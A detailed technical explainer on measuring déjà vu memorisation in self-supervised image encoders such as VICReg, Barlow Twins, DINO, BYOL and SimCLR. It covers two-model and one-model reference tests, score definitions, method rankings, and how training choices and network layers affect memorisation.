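Meehan and colleagues measure déjà vu memorisation by training two encoders, a target and a reference, with the same method on different photographs. Only the target is trained on the image under test. If the object can be correctly identified from a background crop using the target but not the reference, the target probably stored something about that photograph. In a comparison of five self-supervised methods and an ordinary classifier, VICReg and Barlow Twins scored more than twice as high as any of the others.

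### Splitting ImageNet

The test has to separate each object from its background, so it needs photographs with a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the labelled object. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training photographs. The déjà vu paper gives the number with boxes as around 150,000 in its main text and 456,567 in its appendix. The researchers divide the boxed photographs equally between two sets, A and B. They take 500,000 of the 824,600 photographs without boxes, by the appendix's count, as a public set, which neither encoder trains on.

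The main experiments use 300,000 photographs in each training set, 300 per class. By the appendix's count, half of the boxed photographs come to about 228,000, so each set needs at least 72,000 more. These come from the photographs without boxes, and A and B may share some of them. The overlap does not invalidate the test, because the researchers test only boxed photographs, and none of those are in both sets. Both encoders learn the same correlations from the shared photographs.

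One encoder then trains on A and another on B, with the same settings. For a photograph from A, the encoder trained on A is the target model and the one trained on B is the reference model. For a photograph from B, the roles are reversed. The published scores are averages over the two cases.

This procedure takes far less compute than training 2,000 networks, as Feldman and Zhang did, but it measures something slightly different. The reference model is trained without the tested photograph and without most of the rest of set A. If A contains two near-identical photographs of a swan and B contains neither, the test can therefore count both as memorised, whereas a leave-one-out comparison would probably miss them. If one copy is in A and the other in B, it may also be possible to infer the swan using the reference model, and the test then treats the link as a correlation rather than memorisation.

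### From a background crop to a guess

For each tested photograph, the procedure is as follows:

1. Cut out the largest rectangle that does not overlap any bounding box. Skip the photograph if this crop is smaller than 100 by 100 pixels.
2. Pass the crop through the target model's backbone and projector to get a vector.
3. Pass the 500,000 public photographs through the same network and find the 100 whose vectors are closest to the crop's, by ordinary Euclidean distance.
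4. Take the most common label among these 100 neighbours as the guess.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the reference model.

The reference model does much better than random guessing, because an object can often be guessed from its background. Its accuracy is the baseline for the target model. The number of neighbours matters little. For VICReg trained on 300 photographs per class, Meehan and colleagues found that any number between 50 and 300 worked well. They chose 100 because their smallest training sets had 100 photographs per class.

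For a correct guess, the encoder must place the water near the swan from the same photograph, which it does through memorisation. It must also place that swan near other black swans in the public set, which depends on how well the projector's output separates classes in general. If that separation is poor, the test can miss an association that the encoder has stored.

Few image collections have bounding boxes, so the researchers also tried using the lower left corner of each photograph as the background. They found roughly the same trends but slightly less memorisation. They attribute the difference to corners that contain part of the object, since the reference model can then recognise it too.

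### Confidence and the déjà vu score

Meehan and colleagues judge how trustworthy each guess is from the entropy of the neighbours' label proportions, which is low when most neighbours agree. In an invented example, if 80 of the 100 neighbours are black swans and 20 are ducks, the entropy is 0.50. If 30 are ducks, 25 are pelicans, 25 are black swans and 20 are otters, it is 1.38, so the first guess ranks as more confident. An attacker could compute this ranking without knowing the true labels and use it to pick out the photographs whose objects are easiest to recover.

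For the 1% of photographs with the most confident guesses, the VICReg target model was right nearly 95% of the time. The most confident guesses are therefore reliable, but they include objects that can be inferred from the background alone. Measuring the share due to memorisation requires subtracting the reference model's accuracy.

The déjà vu score makes this subtraction at a chosen level of confidence. At 20%, it is

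$$\text{score}_{20}=\text{acc}_{\text{target}}(T_{20})-\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}(R_{20}),$$

where $T_{20}$ is the fifth of the photographs with the most confident guesses under the target model, and $R_{20}$ is the fifth with the most confident guesses under the reference model. The two groups can contain different photographs.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 1,000 test photographs, so each model's most confident fifth has 200. The target model identifies the object correctly in 140 of its 200 (70%), and the reference model does so in 80 of its own 200 (40%), so the déjà vu score is 30. If the reference model is right for only 40 of the target model's 200 photographs (20%), the gap between the models on those photographs is 50 points.

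The score can even be zero when memorisation is common. If the target model's most confident guesses come from memorised photographs and the reference model's come from basketball courts and other revealing backgrounds, both sets of guesses could be 80% correct. The score measures how much an attacker who can choose which guesses to trust gains overall from having a model trained on the photographs, not the percentage of photographs that the encoder has memorised.

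The choice of 20% may also favour a high score for VICReg. Meehan and colleagues chose it because the gap between VICReg's two accuracy curves was near its widest there. If another method's gap is widest at 5% or 50%, a score at 20% would understate how much its target model reveals.

### Sorting the photographs into four groups

To estimate how many photographs are affected, the researchers drop the confidence ranking and check whether each model's guess is right for every test photograph. This gives four groups:

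| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Target model right** | Correlated | Memorised |
| **Target model wrong** | Misrepresented | Unassociated |

A basketball court usually falls in the correlated group, because any encoder can link it to a basketball. A plain patch of sky is unassociated because it isn't linked to any particular object. The misrepresented group would be empty if not for chance, since the reference model has no advantage on a photograph that only the target model trained on.

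On photographs that the target model has not memorised, each model should be equally likely to do better by chance. The size of the misrepresented group therefore estimates how many photographs are in the memorised group by chance. After 1,000 epochs of VICReg training, the memorised group contained more than 15% of the photographs and the misrepresented group less than 5%. Meehan and colleagues conclude that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set.

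The 10% is also the déjà vu score for all the photographs together. The target model's accuracy is the correlated share plus the memorised share, and the reference model's is the correlated share plus the misrepresented share, so subtracting one from the other cancels the correlated share. If 150 of 1,000 photographs are memorised, 50 are misrepresented and, say, 100 are correlated, the target model is right for 250 and the reference model for 150. The gap is 10 percentage points, and it would be the same for any number of correlated photographs.

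The subtraction estimates how many photographs are memorised, but not which ones. If 50 of the 150 photographs in the memorised group were there by luck, one in three would be a false alarm. The estimate also covers only photographs with a box and a large enough background, so applying it to the whole training set assumes that close-ups behave similarly. It is also too low in some ways, because it leaves out stored details, such as an animal's colour, and stored associations that the reference model can also predict.

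### The ranking of the six models

The table lists each model's déjà vu score at 20% confidence and its linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Training method | Déjà vu score | Probe on projector | Probe on backbone | Accuracy lost in projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 8.0 | 54.3% | 59.4% | 5.1 points |
| Supervised (trained on labels) | 8.9 | 55.3% | 61.1% | 5.8 points |
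| SimCLR | 10.0 | 44.2% | 54.1% | 9.9 points |
| DINO | 14.5 | 26.3% | 55.7% | 29.4 points |
| Barlow Twins | 30.5 | 33.7% | 54.4% | 20.7 points |
| VICReg | 33.2 | 40.3% | 55.2% | 14.9 points |

The backbone accuracies are far below the 73.2% that Barlow Twins and VICReg reached in 2021 when trained on all of ImageNet. They are also close together, so this usual measure for comparing encoders indicates little about how much each one memorised. SimCLR and Barlow Twins differ by only 0.3 points in backbone accuracy, but Barlow Twins has three times the déjà vu score.

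The supervised model's low score is surprising because its training rewards the association that the test measures. It is trained on the same random crops as the other models, and it has to predict "dam" or "black swan" even when a crop contains only water. VICReg is trained without labels, yet its projector reveals far more about the objects in its training photographs. However, the test uses a different kind of output for the supervised model. This model has the same projector design as VICReg, plus a final layer that gives a score for each of the 1,000 classes, and the nearest-neighbour search uses those class scores.

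BYOL is the only self-supervised method that scores below the supervised model. It also has the highest backbone accuracy of the five, so failed training does not explain its low score. Meehan and colleagues do not claim to know why the methods differ, and they leave BYOL's resistance to memorisation for future work.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

The table has no error bars, but the number of test photographs gives a rough estimate of one source of error. If there are 150,000 boxed photographs, each direction of the test has at most 75,000, and the most confident fifth of those is at most 15,000. An accuracy near 50% measured on 15,000 photographs has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The score is the difference between two accuracies, so its error is about 0.6 points, and averaging over the two directions reduces that to about 0.4.

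An error of this size can't explain the 16-point gap between DINO and Barlow Twins. It could account for much of the 0.9-point gap between BYOL and the supervised model, so their order is uncertain. VICReg's 2.7-point lead over Barlow Twins is larger than this error, but encoders trained with the same method may also differ if they start from different random weights. Averaging over the two directions doesn't show how much they differ, because both directions use the same pair of encoders.

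Kokhlikyan and colleagues later ran the two-model test on VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO with training sets of 300,000 photographs, and DINO again scored substantially lower than the other two. This held both for all photographs and for the most confident 20%, so the choice of that cutoff does not explain DINO's position. They found the same order with simpler reference models. The repeat is not fully independent, because three of its five authors also worked on the original test and it used code from that study. Any bias in the DINO recipe or in the nearest-neighbour search may therefore have carried over.

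### Unequal and missing training recipes

All six models use a ResNet-101 backbone and train for 1,000 epochs. The self-supervised ones use batches of 1,024 images and the LARS optimiser. Sharing a backbone removes the difference in architecture that complicates many comparisons with DINO, but this setup departs from DINO's standard recipe of a transformer and the AdamW optimiser.

VICReg's projector had three layers of 8,192 units, while SimCLR's had two layers, with 2,048 and 256 units. *Towards Democratizing Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2023) argues that researchers should compare methods with the same projector, because each method's official projector was found separately and has a large effect on the results. With a batch size of 1,024, SimCLR's accuracy was 61.3% with one projector layer, 69.3% with two and 70.3% with three. Bordes and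 Vincent also co-wrote the déjà vu paper, but it kept the original projectors for VICReg and SimCLR.

This matters more for memorisation than for accuracy, because the déjà vu test uses the projector's output. A wide, deep projector has more capacity to store links between crops, and the two methods with the highest scores normally have such projectors. The gap between them and SimCLR could therefore come from the projector, the loss or both. The supervised model suggests that size alone is not enough, since it has VICReg's projector but scores only 8.9. However, its loss does not train it to match two views of a photograph, so we cannot infer from its score what SimCLR would store with the same projector.

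The paper doesn't give enough detail to make this comparison for BYOL, Barlow Twins or DINO. Its appendix lists the projector, learning rate and loss settings for VICReg and SimCLR, and the projector and learning rate for the supervised model, but none of these for the other three methods. The missing details for DINO include the number of output categories, the teacher's temperature and whether training used small crops. Small crops could matter a great deal because matching them to large ones can link a background directly to its object.

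The training library narrows down how two of the three methods, VICReg and Barlow Twins, could have been trained. Meehan and colleagues used FFCV-SSL, which Bordes and colleagues released with a single script for training SimCLR, VICReg, Barlow Twins and BYOL. Bordes and colleagues do not list DINO among the script's methods, so the DINO runs probably needed additional code. Even for Barlow Twins, the script does not determine the settings. Bordes and colleagues got their best single-GPU result with a weight λ of 0.0025 on the off-diagonal term and the AdamW optimiser, whereas the déjà vu test used LARS. VISSL's *Train Barlow Twins model*, a guide to a library of self-supervised training code, gives a λ of 0.0051.

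Settings like these can change the déjà vu score without changing accuracy much. The ranking uses VICReg's recommended weight on the invariance term, which gives nearly VICReg's highest déjà vu score. The table compares only one recipe for each method, and another reasonable recipe might have given a different order.

### Can the test read DINO's projector?

DINO has the second-highest backbone accuracy among the self-supervised methods (55.7%) but the lowest projector accuracy in the table (26.3%). DINO may therefore link backgrounds to objects as strongly as VICReg does, and the test may fail to detect this because DINO's projector output separates the classes poorly.

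In an invented example, two encoders each place 40% of the background crops next to the object from the same photograph. In the first encoder, 80% of those objects lie among public photographs of their own class, so the test recovers 32% of the objects. In the second, only 40% of them do, so the test recovers 16%. Both encoders have linked the same number of backgrounds to their objects, but on this test the first appears to memorise twice as much.

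The test's use of Euclidean distance could make this worse. VICReg's loss also uses Euclidean distance to pull views together, but SimCLR and BYOL compare only the directions of vectors, and DINO compares probabilities after a softmax. Those probabilities do not change if every score rises by the same amount. The scores (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 2) give identical probabilities but are about 3.5 apart, while (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) favour different categories but are only about 1.4 apart. If the test used DINO's raw scores, it could therefore pick the wrong nearest neighbours. The appendix does not specify whether the researchers rescaled the vectors first or which layer of DINO's projector they read.

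However, low overall accuracy need not limit a score based on the most confident guesses. VICReg's projector has a probe accuracy of 40.3%, yet its most confident 1% of guesses are nearly 95% correct. Barlow Twins is a closer comparison for DINO, with a projector accuracy of 33.7%, only 7.4 points above DINO's. Its déjà vu score is still more than twice as high. Poor class separation could fully explain DINO's lower score only if the test became much less sensitive as projector accuracy fell from 34% to 26%.

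Dividing each score by the projector's probe accuracy is a crude correction, and it gives 0.91 for Barlow Twins, 0.82 for VICReg, 0.55 for DINO, 0.23 for SimCLR and 0.15 for BYOL. VICReg's lead over DINO shrinks from a factor of 2.3 to 1.5, and DINO moves further above SimCLR. The correction has no firm basis, because the probe is a trained linear classifier applied to whole, unseen images, while the test finds neighbours for background crops from training images. Still, it suggests that the projector could explain part of the gap between DINO and VICReg, though explaining all of it would take a larger effect.

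BYOL's result rules out the broader objection that every low score comes from a projector whose output the test cannot use. BYOL's projector has the highest probe accuracy of the self-supervised methods, at 54.3%, and the lowest déjà vu score. A method that learns from a moving-average teacher can therefore score low even when its output separates the classes well. DINO has the same kind of teacher, which makes a low score for it more plausible but does not confirm it, because DINO's projector sorts images into categories and loses far more of the backbone's class information than BYOL's does.

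Testing the backbones would largely avoid the problem. The backbone accuracies of SimCLR, Barlow Twins, VICReg and DINO all lie between 54.1% and 55.7%, so the test should work about equally well on all four. When Meehan and colleagues tested the backbones of VICReg and SimCLR, the order reversed, and SimCLR's showed markedly more memorisation. They did not report a backbone score for DINO, but VICReg's was near zero, so DINO's could hardly be lower. DINO's large advantage over VICReg in the table therefore cannot extend to the backbone, which is the part of the network that most people use.

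## Which training choices raise or lower the déjà vu score

The ranking of the methods uses one training recipe for each, and VICReg's place in it depends heavily on that recipe. After 250 epochs VICReg scored under 10, lower than the 14.5 that DINO reached after 1,000 epochs. Meehan and colleagues varied VICReg's training one choice at a time:

| What varied | Range | Held fixed | Déjà vu score |
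|---|---|---|---|
| Training length | 250 to 1,000 epochs | 300,000 photographs | Rose from under 10 to over 30 |
| Training set | 100,000 to 500,000 photographs | 1,000 epochs | Almost unchanged |
| Backbone | ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, and small to large transformers | 300,000 photographs | Higher for larger networks |
| Invariance weight | Values around and above 25 | 100,000 photographs | Near its peak at 25, much lower at large weights |
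| Fine-tuning | 0 to 20 epochs | A model trained for 1,000 epochs | Fell for about 5 epochs, then climbed back |
| Layer tested | Backbone to projector output | The trained model | Near zero at the backbone, high at the output |

### More epochs and more photographs

The scores for different training lengths come from checkpoints of the same 1,000-epoch run. Under VICReg's usual schedule, the learning rate is still about 85% of its peak after 250 epochs. Networks often fit their training data more closely as the learning rate drops, so a run scheduled to end at 250 epochs might score higher than the 250-epoch checkpoint did.

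A standard overfitting check, the gap between a linear probe's accuracy on training images and on new ones, would not reveal the rise. After epoch 250, this gap changed by only a few percentage points while the déjà vu score tripled. When the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 photographs, the gap shrank by more than half but the déjà vu score stayed almost flat. A developer who watched only the gap would conclude that the larger set had reduced memorisation.

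Extra data might still lower the déjà vu score, even though the score stayed flat as the training set grew. Every run lasted 1,000 epochs, so each photograph appeared 1,000 times at every set size, and the number of training steps grew from about 98,000 to 488,000. If the number of steps had been fixed instead, each photograph in a set five times as large would have appeared only 200 times, and the results for training length suggest that the score would then have been lower.

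Two later results also suggest that the flat trend does not always hold. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found less memorisation in released models trained on all of ImageNet than in versions trained on 300,000 photographs, though the released models came from separate training runs and may differ in other ways. In *MultiMem*, Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models, which match pictures with captions, memorise more when trained on less data.

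Larger networks generally memorised more. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 gave similar results, and both memorised more than ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Transformers showed the same trend, but more weakly. In the *MultiMem* experiments, larger CLIP models also memorised more than smaller ones.

### The weights inside the loss

VICReg memorises most when the invariance weight is in a fairly narrow range, and the recommended value of 25 is close to the peak. Larger weights lowered the déjà vu score substantially but barely changed the linear probe's accuracy on new images.

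This is surprising, because the invariance term is the part of the loss that pulls a patch of water towards the swan beside it. One possible reason is that a large invariance weight indirectly weakens the covariance term. Suppose that, when each output number has a standard deviation of 1, two views of a picture differ by an average squared distance of 0.5 per number. If the network scales its outputs by a factor *s* below 1, the invariance and variance terms together cost

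$$0.5\,\lambda s^2+50\,(1-s),$$

where λ is the invariance weight. With λ = 25, shrinking the outputs never pays. With λ = 100, the cost is lowest at *s* = 0.5, which cuts the covariance penalty to a sixteenth. The network then has less reason to keep its output numbers independent, and this may leave less room for details of single photographs. The explanation is a conjecture, but measuring the spread of the outputs at each weight would test it.

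SimCLR similarly memorises the most photographs within a narrow band of temperatures and far fewer outside it, again with little effect on accuracy. Developers could therefore reduce memorisation at the projector without losing much accuracy, but only if they measure memorisation, since they cannot find the band from accuracy alone.

### Fine-tuning on the same photographs

Meehan and colleagues took a VICReg model trained for 1,000 epochs and fine-tuned it to classify the images in its own training set. The déjà vu score fell during the first few epochs as accuracy on new images rose. After about five epochs the score started to climb, and by epoch 20 it was almost back to its original level.

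The fine-tuning used the tested photographs and their labels, so the later rise in the score may come from newly memorised labels rather than the original links between crops. The experiment does not cover the usual case, in which someone downloads an encoder and fine-tunes it on different pictures. The score might stay low there.

### Where in the network the link appears

The déjà vu score fell most when Meehan and colleagues tested a different layer, without changing the training. They tested VICReg at the backbone and after each of the three projector layers. The target and reference models predicted the object about equally well at the backbone and after the first projector layer. Almost all of the difference appeared after the second and third layers.

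They had expected memorisation to be strongest in the projector's last layer, because the loss acts directly on that layer and is lower when every crop of a photograph gets the same vector. In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes and colleagues describe the projector as a buffer that absorbs the biases of the training task before they reach the backbone. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) treats it as an information bottleneck. A stored link between the water and the swan helps to match a crop of one with a crop of the other, so a bottleneck shaped by the loss could keep that link while discarding colour and position.

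The projector receives only the backbone's output, so whatever distinguishes one patch of water from another must already be in that output. Suppose the backbone gives these vectors:

| Crop | Backbone output | After a threshold on the second number |
|---|---|---|
| Water from the swan photograph | (1, 0.1) | + |
| The swan | (0, 1) | + |
| Water from a duck photograph | (1, −0.1) | − |
| The duck | (0, −1) | − |

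In the backbone's output, the two patches of water are close together and far from both birds. A projector that keeps only the sign of the second number maps each patch close to the right bird. A good encoder can distinguish slightly different patches of water without having trained on them. In this example, the projector's weights contain the association between a patch and its bird, and someone with only the backbone cannot recover it from the nearest neighbours.

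SimCLR's backbone, by contrast, showed about as much memorisation as its projector. When Meehan and colleagues repeated their reconstruction of dams using only the backbone, crops of still or running water led to pictures of dams with the target model but not with the reference model. They conclude that withholding the projector may not be enough to protect training images.

They attribute the difference to SimCLR's backbone being closer to the loss, because SimCLR's projector has two layers and VICReg's has three. The number of layers cannot be the full explanation, however, because the output of VICReg's first projector layer is also two layers from the loss and shows almost no memorisation.

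The projector's width may matter more. VICReg's projector has about 151 million weights, over three times as many as the ResNet-101 backbone, while SimCLR's has about 4.7 million. VICReg may therefore have room to store the links it memorises in the projector, while SimCLR may have to store some of them in the backbone. Training each method with the other's projector would test this.

### The ranking for someone who uses only the backbone

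VICReg memorises more than SimCLR at the projector but much less at the backbone. By this test, VICReg is therefore safer if an attacker has access only to the backbone.

The other methods' backbone scores are unknown, because Meehan and colleagues report them only for VICReg and SimCLR. Barlow Twins normally has the same wide projector as VICReg, so its backbone may also score low. BYOL's projector is usually much narrower. BYOL has the lowest projector score in the ranking, but SimCLR's result shows that a method with a low projector score does not always have an even lower backbone score.

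The choice of layer may also explain why two findings about memorisation and accuracy seem to conflict. In their work on SSLMem, Wang and colleagues argue that memorisation helps an encoder perform well on later tasks, yet changing VICReg's invariance weight reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy. SSLMem is computed from the encoder's output, while the weight sweep measured memorisation in the projector. Reducing what the projector memorises need not remove anything useful from the encoder.

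Users do not always discard the projector. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) analysed pretrained models with their projectors and argue that researchers should pay these layers more attention. They cut single objects out of photographs, without the backgrounds, and checked whether objects that often occur together, such as food and forks, had similar vectors. The table gives the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between vector similarity and how often the objects appear together in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Each projector value is the highest within that block of layers.

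| Model | Backbone | First projector block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 3.5 | 22.3 | −4.9 | None |
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 2.6 | 14.7 | 16.8 | −3.4 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 9.0 | 21.5 | 33.4 | 13.9 |

These correlations concern general knowledge about objects, which the déjà vu test subtracts using a reference model. In VICReg, they peak inside the projector and disappear at its output, where déjà vu memorisation is strong. The two experiments used different training sets and backbones, but the contrast suggests that the last layer stores links between particular crops even where it loses the broader pattern.

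DINO has the highest correlation in the table, so its low déjà vu score probably does not mean that it generally fails to associate objects that occur together. Its transformer backbone does not fully explain the high correlation, because MoCo v3 peaked at only 14.8 with the same backbone. On a larger set of objects, VICReg peaked at 49.0 and DINO at 43.3, so DINO's lead depends on the data.

### Does the projector explain the gap between methods?

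Meehan and colleagues did not explain the gap in déjà vu score between VICReg or Barlow Twins and DINO or BYOL. Several explanations are possible, but all are hypotheses, and the sweeps provide only indirect evidence about them. They tested DINO and BYOL after different numbers of epochs, but did not report results for these two methods with other loss settings or at other layers.

Deep, wide projectors may give VICReg and Barlow Twins more capacity to memorise training images. The layer sweep supports this hypothesis, since VICReg's memorisation appears almost entirely in the projector. *Guarding Barlow Twins Against Overfitting with Mixed Samples* (Bandara, De Melo and Patel, 2023) provides related evidence from training Barlow Twins for 1,000 epochs on four small and medium-sized image datasets. With wider outputs, nearest-neighbour accuracy on new images rose at first but often started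 to fall after 400 to 600 epochs. SimCLR did not show this decline on CIFAR-10.

Bandara and colleagues suggest that Barlow Twins memorises individual images because its loss makes the images in a batch interact less than SimCLR's does. They reduced the problem by also training on blends of two images. However, Garrido and colleagues proved that decorrelating the embedding dimensions also separates images, so the two losses differ less than this explanation implies. Falling accuracy on new images is also weak evidence of déjà vu memorisation, which grew in VICReg without a fall in linear-probe accuracy.

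The size sweep shows that the number of weights is not enough to predict the score. If the projector stays the same, replacing ResNet-101 with ResNet-18 removes less than a quarter of VICReg's weights, yet the score fell significantly. A smaller backbone may give the projector less detail for telling one patch of water from another. The supervised model's low score also suggests that a large projector leads to strong memorisation only when combined with certain losses.

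Running the déjà vu test on methods that all use the same projector would separate the effect of the projector from that of the loss. *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) used a similar setup to study the quality of the backbone, replacing the projector in five methods with the same alternative design.

### Exact vectors, soft categories and BYOL's predictor

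Another hypothesis is that the methods memorise different amounts because they compare the two views differently. VICReg and Barlow Twins compare thousands of individual output numbers, which may encourage the network to store exactly which water belongs with which swan. DINO compares probabilities over categories, so it could achieve a low loss by placing the water in a broad category for waterbirds.

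DINO's categories need not be broad, though. The usual 65,536 categories and 300,000 training photographs give an average of fewer than five photographs per category. The invariance sweep is also evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, because making VICReg's views agree more closely reduced memorisation when the invariance weight was large. BYOL, which matches the directions of vectors and uses no categories, has the lowest score of all.

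The predictor between the student's projector and the loss may instead explain BYOL's score. It could learn to turn the vector for the water into the vector for the swan, while the student's projector still places the water among other pictures of water. If the déjà vu test used BYOL's projector output, it would miss this link, just as it finds almost nothing after VICReg's first projector layer.

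Researchers could test BYOL at a different layer by passing the background crop through the student and its predictor, then searching for the nearest public photographs among the teacher's vectors. A much higher déjà vu score would mean that BYOL's apparent resistance to memorisation came partly from the layer originally tested. DINO has no predictor, so the same explanation could not apply to its score.

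### The averaged teacher and the small crops

BYOL and DINO learn from a moving-average teacher, which might smooth out details that the student has just learned about a single photograph. In BYOL's usual recipe, the average initially covers about the last 250 steps, a little less than one epoch of 300,000 photographs in batches of 1,024. This averaging would not remove a detail that the student retains for hundreds of epochs, at least until the averaging constant gets very close to 1.

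The averaged teacher in BYOL and DINO may delay memorisation more than it prevents it. If so, their scores should keep rising in runs longer than the 1,000 epochs that Meehan and colleagues tested. SimCLR has no averaged teacher and still scores lower than DINO, so a method can get a low score without one.

None of the sweeps removed the teacher's averaging, but doing so is feasible. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trained a version of its method, JEM, in which the teacher copied the student after every step, though this version needed slightly different settings. Comparing the déjà vu scores of models trained with and without averaging would show how much it matters, as would adding SimSiam, which has no moving average, to the original ranking.

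DINO's small crops could affect memorisation in either direction. Aubret and colleagues used a classifier to label a million pairs of ordinary ImageNet crops and estimated that about 15% show different things. DINO's standard recipe makes 18 comparisons per picture, which gives the network many more chances to link a background to its object. The training-length sweep suggests that repeated exposure raises the score, which would make DINO's low score harder to explain.

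DINO's extra small crops give the network more varied views, which may make learning general features easier than storing a link for every crop. This could help explain DINO's score but not BYOL's, because BYOL's standard recipe uses only two views. DINO can train without small crops, so researchers could measure their effect by running the déjà vu test on models trained with and without them.

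## Measuring publicly released models without training a second one

Most people use encoders that someone else trained, usually on all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs or far more, but the déjà vu ranking comes from encoders trained for the test on 300,000 photographs each. Kokhlikyan and colleagues adapted the test to released models by replacing the reference encoder with a simpler classifier, and applied it to VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO.

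### Why a released model has no matching reference

A reference model has to train on similar photographs with the same method, but not on the photograph being tested. If the released model was trained on ImageNet's entire training set, only the 50,000 validation photographs remain for the reference model, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues consider these too few to train a second encoder.

Comparing a released model with a reference encoder trained on half of ImageNet, using the other half as test images, could overstate memorisation. The released model would have learned from twice as many photographs, perhaps with a different training recipe, and those differences alone might let it infer more objects from their backgrounds. Retraining the released model on half the data would make the comparison fair, but the score would then measure memorisation in the retrained model. Training a second model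 also takes a lot of compute, especially when the original was trained on a web-scale collection.

### A classifier that sees only backgrounds

The one-model test uses the target model in the same way as the original protocol. It passes a background crop through the encoder and predicts the object by a vote among the crop's nearest neighbours in a set of 500,000 other photographs. But it uses a different estimate of how well anyone could guess the object from the background.

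One version of this estimate uses a ResNet-50 trained with labels to identify the missing object from the background crop alone. It trains on 300,000 photographs, 300 per class, and the test uses a separate 300,000, so the classifier cannot have memorised the tested photographs. It can be trained on one machine with eight GPUs, and the same classifier works for every encoder trained on ImageNet.

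With a large training set, even this can cost as much as a second encoder. The cheaper version is a naive Bayes classifier, which only needs counts. Grounded-SAM, a system that detects and names objects, first attaches tags such as "stove" to each background crop. For a crop *v*, the probability of object *t* is then

$$P(t\mid v)=P(t)\prod_{k\,\text{detected in}\,v}\frac{P(o_k\mid t)}{P(o_k)}.$$

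Here $P(t)$ is the share of photographs that show object *t*, $P(o_k)$ is the share of all crops with tag $o_k$, and $P(o_k\mid t)$ is the same share among crops from photographs of *t*. A tag that is more common around *t* than elsewhere raises the probability. Tags the detector does not find in the crop have no effect.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues give kitchens with stoves, which point to a microwave, as a common correlation in ImageNet. Suppose the detector finds the two tags at these invented rates:

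| Tag | All crops | Microwave photographs | Refrigerator photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1% | 60% | 50% |
| Stove | 0.5% | 30% | 10% |

With 1,000 equally common classes, each object starts with a score of 0.001. The kitchen tag multiplies this by 60 for the microwave and by 50 for the refrigerator, giving 0.06 and 0.05. The stove tag multiplies these scores by 60 and 20, giving 3.6 and 1.0, so the classifier chooses the microwave.

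A value of 3.6 cannot be a probability. The formula produces it by treating the tags as independent. Most stoves are in kitchens, so the formula counts some of the evidence twice. Dividing each value by the total over all classes makes the values sum to 1. If the total is 6, the microwave gets 60%. The division does not change which object ranks first, but the double counting can still make the classifier too confident, which matters for scores based on its most confident guesses.

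If a released encoder also places this crop near microwaves, the test treats the link as correlation. If the crop instead shows only a wall, and walls appear in 20% of all crops and 20% of crops from microwave photographs, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.001. An encoder that still places the crop near microwaves has probably memorised the photograph. In a real case, the released VICReg model revealed a shopping cart from a background crop, while both classifiers predicted something else.

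The detector makes mistakes, so the classifier uses only the tags with the highest detection scores. Using more of these tags made the classifier more accurate and lowered the encoders' déjà vu scores. A poor reference classifier therefore makes an encoder seem to memorise more, because correlations the classifier misses count as memorisation.

### How well the classifiers replace a second encoder

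Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared the two tests on encoders trained on 300,000 photographs, where both tests can run. For VICReg and Barlow Twins, the ResNet gave déjà vu scores similar to those from a second encoder. For both methods, the ResNet and the naive Bayes classifier with two tags also had about the same overall accuracy as the reference encoder. The same five classes were easiest to infer from the background for the nearest-neighbour reference, the ResNet and naive Bayes.

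Using one classifier for all methods changes what the ranking measures. The two-model test uses a separate reference encoder for each method to subtract what that method can infer from correlations. In the one-model test, the reference accuracy is the same for every method, so the gap between two methods' scores over all photographs equals the gap between their target accuracies.

Suppose the target accuracy is 30% for VICReg and 18% for DINO, and the ResNet's accuracy is 12%. Subtracting the ResNet's accuracy gives scores of 18 for VICReg and 6 for DINO. If a DINO reference encoder would have reached only 8%, DINO's two-model score would be 10, so using the ResNet makes its score 4 points too low. This bias cannot explain all of DINO's deficit at 300,000 photographs, because DINO also scored much lower in the two-model test. The released models have no two-model test to compare against.

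The references are much less reliable for single photographs, where they agree in only about 40% of cases. The three self-supervised references agree with each other no more often than that, so the simpler classifiers are not the only source of the disagreement.

To find clearer cases of correlation, the researchers selected photographs whose object all three self-supervised references had identified. They then checked how many of these objects the classifiers could also identify:

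| Classifier | All selected photographs | Most confident cases |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 1 tag | 32.0% | 13.5% |
| Naive Bayes, 2 tags | 45.3% | 35.1% |
| Naive Bayes, 5 tags | 54.5% | 75.7% |
| Naive Bayes, 20 tags | 59.3% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 58.0% | 86.5% |

The 86.5% was probably measured on very few photographs. Every figure in the last column is a multiple of 1/37, which suggests a sample of 37 with 32 correct. If so, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 94%.

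The ResNet thus misses 42% of the correlations that three encoders found independently. If a released encoder also finds one of these, the test wrongly counts the photograph as memorised. The test makes the opposite error when the ResNet identifies an object that a second encoder would have missed. The two kinds of error can largely cancel in the total.

For example, suppose two references each identify the object in 150 of 1,000 photographs, with 86 in common, or 40% of the 214 that at least one gets right. If the target gets 400 right, including all 214, each reference gives a list of 250 memorised photographs, a rate of 25%. But 64 of the photographs on each list are missing from the other, so changing the reference replaces about a quarter of the list without changing the rate.

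The one-model test can estimate how much an encoder memorises overall if the reference's accuracy is about right, but it cannot establish that the encoder has memorised a particular photograph. The two-model test has much the same weakness because its references often disagree. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest using the tests together. Counting a photograph as memorised only when every reference fails would also reduce false alarms.

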